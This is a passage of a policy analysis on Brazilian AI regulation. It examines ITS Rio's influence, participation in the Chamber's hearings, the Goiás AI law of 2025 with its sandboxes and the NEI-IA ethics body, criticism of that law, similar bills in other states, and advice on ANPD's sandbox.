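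The Senate left consumer cases under the consumer code and most others under the ordinary rules of civil liability, so Idec's preferred rule applies to only some cases. ITS Rio takes no position on the general question in its note. The two approaches are compatible in principle, because a country could let firms test products under light advance rules and make them pay for any resulting damage. This would also answer the question the institute's proposal leaves open.

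Data Privacy Brasil, a research and training organisation that works on data protection and digital rights, disagrees with ITS Rio more directly. Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça (2025) set out its case in *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*, a study of the Chamber's hearings. They present the study as analysis rather than the organisation's official view, but write the conclusion in its name. The organisation wants a Brazilian model based on the Constitution's principles of human dignity and equality, and denies that putting rights first holds back innovation. It argues that clear rules increase public trust and give investors certainty.

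ITS Rio also appeals to legal certainty, but it thinks early definitions reduce that certainty because nobody can foresee how the technology will develop. The disagreement is partly about timing. A firm that knows its duties before it builds a product can plan for them, but it may waste money if the law's categories turn out to be wrong. Waiting for evidence avoids that waste but leaves people less protected in the meantime.

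### Who spoke in the Chamber

The committee held 12 hearings, 11 of them with outside speakers. Rodrigues and colleagues classified the speakers by sector and averaged each sector's percentage across the hearings. Business had the largest share, at 33.1%, followed by government at 27.7% and civil society at 21.6%. They report 15% for academics, but the same calculation gives 17.6%, which brings the total to 100%.

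Fabro Steibel spoke for ITS Rio at the 6 August 2025 hearing on how the state should organise AI oversight. He was the only civil society speaker among seven. The others were four officials, including one from the data protection authority, and representatives of the banking and insurance industries. Bruno Bioni spoke for Data Privacy Brasil at an earlier hearing, so that organisation took part in the process it later studied.

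Half of civil society's total comes from two hearings about copyright, where the speakers counted as civil society included representatives of record companies and book publishers. In the other nine hearings, civil society averaged 13%. Even that figure includes Conexis Brasil, an association of telecoms companies, which the study counts as civil society in one table and as private in another. Rodrigues and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the two categories is unclear, and they did not examine whom each group really represented.

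Four hearings had no civil society speaker. One was about competitiveness, two were about infrastructure and sandboxes, and the last was about AI in public services. ITS Rio had made detailed proposals on the subjects of the first three.

The hearings were still better than the Marco Civil website at getting organised interests to state their positions in public, since few organisations had commented on the website. The Chamber also published recordings and transcripts, which gave rival groups much more to respond to than the Senate's unpublished submissions had. But the groups, and everyone else, had no shared text to comment on line by line.

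### Wider participation and lighter rules

ITS Rio's demand for participation does not depend on its view of risk tiers, since someone who wanted a stricter law would have just as much reason to ask for published submissions and reasoned replies. Rodrigues and colleagues praise the openness of the Chamber's hearings, worry about the influence of business in them, and defend firm protection of rights.

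In the technical note, however, the two demands are hard to separate. ITS Rio wanted sector regulators to set the risk grades later, with broad participation, so participation would replace some of the protection that a fixed rule gives in advance. That might work if affected people could take part in every sector. Companies already deal with their regulators, but a small consumer group would have to follow health, education and finance at once. The empty civil society seats at the Chamber's hearings on sandboxes suggest that such groups could easily drop out.

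The note's list of who should take part also leans towards business. ITS Rio names academics, productive sectors, start-ups and investors, then Brazilian society in general. It says vulnerable groups would benefit from more accessible technology, but does not include them or consumer organisations among those to consult.

More rounds of consultation would also have postponed the law, which would have suited anyone who preferred lighter rules. But it would be unfair to conclude that ITS Rio wanted consultation only to stall, because it offered replacement articles and made competition proposals that large technology companies, including some on its own 2016 list of sponsors and partners, would not have welcomed.

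ITS Rio's role had changed since the Marco Civil. In 2009, its future directors helped consult the public on principles before anyone had drafted the law. In a 2024 document, the institute recommended a particular kind of AI regulation to Gomes while also urging him to let society decide which kind suited Brazil.

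## The Goiás AI law of 2025 and advice to federal bodies

While the federal bill was pending in the Chamber, the state of Goiás, in central Brazil, passed its own AI law. Governor Ronaldo Caiado signed Complementary Law 205 on 19 May 2025. Its 79 articles cover subjects from data centres to school lessons, and several match requests ITS Rio had made to the Senate a year earlier. Lemos reportedly led the drafting.

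### Who wrote the law

The official text, Estado de Goiás' *Lei Complementar nº 205, de 19 de maio de 2025* (2025), lists only the governor as author. But on 29 July 2025 the state gave Lemos its highest honour, the Grand Order of Merit Anhanguera, for his contribution to the law.

It is harder to tell whom he was working for. He reportedly coordinated a public consultation on the proposal, run by ITS Rio and Abranet, an association of Brazilian internet companies. If so, he acted at least partly for the institute. But he is also a partner in a law firm. No public document seems to describe his role in Goiás or show whether anyone paid for the work.

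There is no known record of an open consultation on a draft either, such as a published draft, list of contributors or set of comments like those for the Marco Civil in 2009 and 2010. ITS Rio held workshops on AI at the Campus Party technology festivals, including one in Goiás. According to ITS Rio's *O que queremos da inteligência artificial?*, participants there recommended an agenda for sustainable AI. The law has a chapter on sustainability, but a workshop on what people want from AI does not give them a chance to comment on a bill.

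In its *Requerimento de transparência na consulta pública do Projeto de Lei 2.338/2023*, a request to the Senate, ITS Rio pointed out that the public sent more than 72,000 contributions for the 1988 Constitution and that all of them are still available. It called this availability essential for understanding the country's legislative history. Nobody can yet trace the history of the Goiás law in that way.

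The bill has a 2025 number, so it became law in less than five months, whereas the Marco Civil spent more than two and a half years in Congress. The Goiás assembly passed the bill unanimously, according to *IA com sotaque goiano*, an opinion piece in O Popular. The bill's contents probably helped it pass. The law mostly offers money, facilities and lighter rules, and it sets no fines, so few organised groups had a reason to oppose it.

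### Freedom to build and a preference for open AI

Article 6 lets companies develop, sell and use AI for any lawful purpose and allows the state to intervene only in exceptional cases. Article 2 forbids public authorities from presuming that a lawful technology is risky while it is still in development or not yet in use. The rule resembles ITS Rio's demand that senators base risk labels on evidence. But officials are bound to have little evidence about a system nobody has used, so the rule favours the developer at that stage.

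The law also directs state agencies to prefer open software and open AI models in all public projects. An agency that wants a closed product must give a technical reason. The state can offer grants and tax breaks for open AI, and is to set up a computing centre with the Federal University of Goiás for researchers, students and small firms. The stated aims include competition, security and less dependence on outside suppliers. Open models also make it easier for outsiders to inspect what the government is using. However, the law doesn't define how much of a model its developer must publish for it to count as open. Some companies release a model's trained parameters but keep the training data secret, and an agency could reasonably classify such a model as either open or closed.

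### Rights against automated decisions

Article 8 gives people the right to know when an automated system is making a decision about them, and the right not to suffer unlawful discrimination. If the decision significantly affects their interests, they can also ask which facts the system relied on, but this right doesn't cover the system's programming, rules or reasoning.

Article 8 has wide exceptions. It does not apply when a human takes the final decision, even if an AI system supplied the report or prediction behind it. A decision could therefore fall outside the article even if an employee simply approves whatever score the system produces. The article also allows statistical risk analysis in insurance, credit, health and public security if the evidence makes the conclusion reasonable. The only grounds it rules out are ethnicity, religious belief, sexual orientation and gender, which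 leaves out age, disability and income.

People who use public services get more protection. They are entitled to reasons for a decision and can appeal to a human. For essential services, a human must review a decision before it takes effect. This protects people whose benefits depend on the result, though the government decides which services count as essential.

### Two sandboxes

ITS Rio had asked the Senate to require at least one regulatory sandbox. Goiás created two, one of them permanent. Companies, universities and other organisations can apply to the permanent one with any innovative AI project, and projects that use open software get extra weight in the selection. The state must publish regular reports on the results, including the difficulties.

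The other sandbox is for autonomous agents, AI systems that act without continuous human supervision and may, for example, make payments. During a trial the state can temporarily relax specific rules. In return the developer must:

- set limits on what the agent may do;
- provide a way to shut it down at once;
- tell the public how it works;
- get informed consent from the people who take part.

An agent that passes can receive an official certificate, which brings simpler regulatory treatment in the state.

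This fits ITS Rio's preference for evidence from supervised use, but a state can relax only its own rules. A company in a Goiás trial is still subject to federal data protection and liability law, which may worry developers more than state law does.

### The ethics and innovation body

The law makes a new body, the Centre for Ethics and Innovation in Artificial Intelligence (NEI-IA), responsible for both sandboxes. The NEI-IA is formally consultative but has considerable power in practice, because it sets the admission criteria for the permanent sandbox, supervises the trials and issues certificates. It also reviews agencies' reasons for avoiding open software and sets priorities for the computing centre.

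NEI-IA belongs to the General Secretariat of Government, whose representative chairs it. The law requires equal numbers of members from the public and non-state sectors and reserves a seat for a civil society organisation that works on digital rights or sustainable development. The state must fill that seat through a public selection process.

Only three organisations appear in the preliminary result, published in August 2025 under Secretaria-Geral de Governo de Goiás' *Edital nº 01/2025/SGG* (2025). ABEP-TIC, which represents state governments' own IT bodies, came first with 6 points. The Instituto Euvaldo Lodi, part of the industry confederation's network, had 4.25, and Sindinformática, an IT employers' association, had 2.75. None of them obviously represents people whom an automated decision might harm. The seat was open to groups that do, but they apparently did not apply, and they were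 also absent from some of the Chamber's hearings.

On 15 October 2025 the governor appointed the members. Estado de Goiás' *Decreto de 15 de outubro de 2025* (2025) names Fabro Steibel as a full member and Celina Bottino as an alternate. It lists both as AI specialists, under the heading of organised civil society, without mentioning ITS Rio. Three of the ten full members are specialists. The law requires a public selection only for the reserved civil society seat and gives no procedure for choosing specialists, so the governor was free to pick them.

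A place on NEI-IA gives ITS Rio a say in how officials apply the law after it passes, a stage missing from its theory of how research becomes law. Steibel can help decide which projects enter the sandbox and what the state learns from them, and he can take that experience to the federal debate.

It also creates conflicts of interest. Members are unpaid, which removes one possible conflict, but a technology company listed as a sponsor or partner of ITS Rio could apply for a trial or a certificate. The institute's reputation is also at stake if its founder wrote the law that its staff now help carry out and assess. The law has no rule on when a member must step aside. NEI-IA's internal rules could include one, but the 90-day deadline for approving them passed in August, two months before the governor appointed the members.

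### Criticism and defence

The sharpest published criticism of the Goiás law comes from supporters of the federal bill. *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA*, a July 2025 newspaper essay by Bruno Bioni, Laura Schertel Mendes and Virgilio Almeida, calls the law deregulation and compares it to Texas's efforts to attract Silicon Valley companies. Bioni is the founding director of Data Privacy Brasil, Mendes was rapporteur of the Senate's commission of jurists, and Almeida is a former federal official for information technology policy.

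They object that the law puts the rights of developers and operators ahead of those of the people AI affects. This is partly fair. The chapter they have in mind also covers users and non-users, but it starts with companies' freedom to operate and qualifies most individual rights. They also complain that two chapters are meant to attract data centres without clearly reserving computing power for Brazilian industry or universities. The law gives priority to projects that share computing power with researchers and small firms, and it creates the public computing centre, but it does not require private data centres to reserve any.

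Their best argument is that NEI-IA is open to political and ideological interference because it sits under the government secretariat. The governor appoints its members and the secretariat chairs it, which supports this argument. They prefer the federal bill's network of regulators.

Article 76 of the Goiás law forbids the state to set up a commission from a single profession, "such as those formed only by lawyers", to work on AI legislation, and requires members from several sectors instead. This rule reads like a criticism of Mendes's commission of jurists. It also writes ITS Rio's preference for multistakeholder drafting into law. The same article orders a public consultation on how well the policy works, to be held four years after the law took effect, too late for any comments to shape the original choices.

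The state's main defence of the law, *Nota Técnica Lei Complementar estadual nº 205* (Oliveira, 2025), came before the essay and deals with whether a state may legislate on AI at all. Rafael Arruda Oliveira, the state's attorney general, accepts that only the federal government can make civil law, including the rules on liability. He argues that Goiás kept to subjects open to the states, such as education, research, consumer protection and its own administration, and did not create a general regime for AI. He adds that the law would stay fully valid even if Congress passed a national AI law.

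Oliveira's account suits most of the law, which deals with incentives and public services, but is less convincing for Article 48, which applies to AI built into physical products such as cars, medical equipment and household appliances. Developers, operators and distributors must provide strong encryption and automatic security updates, and devices in critical areas need independent audits. A manufacturer would find it hard to follow these general product rules in only one state. Oliveira's confidence about a future national law also depends on that law not conflicting with the Goiás law. Where both the states and the federal government can legislate, the Constitution suspends state rules that conflict with later federal ones, so the Chamber's version of Bill 2338 could still suspend parts of the Goiás law.

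The conference paper *Inovação tecnológica em Goiás* is more sympathetic, describing the law as a welcome and pioneering framework, but it finds that the law lacks concrete ways to carry it out and evaluate it. It recommends economic incentives, digital infrastructure, technical training and independent oversight.

### Bills in other states

On 20 May 2025, the day after Caiado signed the law, Carlos Lula, a deputy in the north-eastern state of Maranhão, introduced a very similar bill. In his justification, he calls the Goiás law a "relevant reference" but insists that his text adapts it to local needs (Assembleia Legislativa do Maranhão, *Política Maranhense de Fomento à Inovação e ao Uso Ético*, 2025). In July, Stuart Castro introduced a much shorter bill in Ceará, *Dispõe sobre a Política Estadual de Fomento à Inovação em Inteligência Artificial* (2025), which repeats the four aims of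 the Goiás law almost word for word and reuses the name NEI-IA without mentioning Goiás.

| Provision | Goiás law | Maranhão bill | Ceará bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open AI | Preferred in public projects | Preferred in publicly funded projects | Encouraged |
| Sandbox | Two, required | Optional | One, permanent |
| Ethics body | NEI-IA | None | NEI-IA |
| Ban on presuming risk | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on single-profession commissions | Yes | Yes | No |
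| Review of the policy | After four years | Every three years, plus a consultation after four | None |

The Maranhão bill certainly borrows from the Goiás text and even keeps its preference for biomethane as a power source for data centres. Lula left out the ethics body because a deputy's bill cannot create new administrative structures. He also changed the balance of rights, including disability and social or economic condition among the forbidden grounds for discrimination but limiting the right to information about automated decisions to the public sector.

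So both bills quickly reused the drafting. Neither mentions ITS Rio, which may or may not have helped. The institute's list of skills does not include this form of influence. Copying a finished law takes a busy legislator far less work than holding a consultation, and the legislator can drop the parts that ITS Rio might value most. Lula removed the ban on presuming risk and made the sandbox optional.

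### Advice to federal bodies

ITS Rio also advises the federal government and has proposed an AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil. Britain and several other countries have government institutes that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Judging by its name, the Brazilian institute would also address the economic benefits of AI. It is unclear whether the government will adopt the proposal.

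The institute's advice on sandboxes is much more detailed. In late 2023 the data protection authority, ANPD, consulted the public on a sandbox for AI and personal data. ITS Rio answered its 17 questions together with UERJ Reg., a research group on economic regulation at Rio de Janeiro State University's law school. Their submission, *Consulta Pública ANPD Sandbox Regulatório*, starts from the fact that ANPD can act only where a project uses personal data. They therefore advised it to follow the British and Norwegian sandboxes, which focus on data protection, whereas Spain's focuses on AI itself.

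They were also cautious about relaxing the law. A sandbox can work without suspending any rules, because the regulator can help a company understand how existing law applies to its product. If ANPD needed to go further, they suggested that it suspend its own penalties for a fixed time within the trial, because they thought suspending statutes could run into legal obstacles. Human rights and basic legal principles would still apply. Applicants would have to list every rule that might affect their test, and a company that left one out could lose its place.

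The submission would let companies of any size take part, at any stage of development. It recommends judging each project partly by how serious the possible harm is, and says some risks could be high enough to disqualify a project. ANPD could also exclude tests on children. This case-by-case approach is fairly consistent with ITS Rio's later objection to the Senate's risk tiers, since the regulator would judge a particular product and not a whole category. The submission also asks for a more flexible timeline than ANPD's proposed 18 to 24 months, with up to 36 months for complex technologies such as generative AI.

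They also proposed that ANPD use an open call with published criteria to choose an expert committee balanced among academia, business and civil society. The committee would advise on the choice of projects, if possible without knowing who had applied, and publish reports of its meetings. ANPD would make the final decision. In Goiás, by contrast, the law does not require an open call for specialists, and NEI-IA runs the sandbox itself.

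The biographies at the end show that two of the eight authors and reviewers were associates at Lemos's law firm, Rennó Penteado Sampaio. The disclosure is useful because such a firm may well have clients who want to enter a sandbox. It is unclear how much of the advice ANPD adopted. But the authority had at least put the same questions to everyone before it settled the design, which is closer to the Marco Civil's method than anything on record for the Goiás law.
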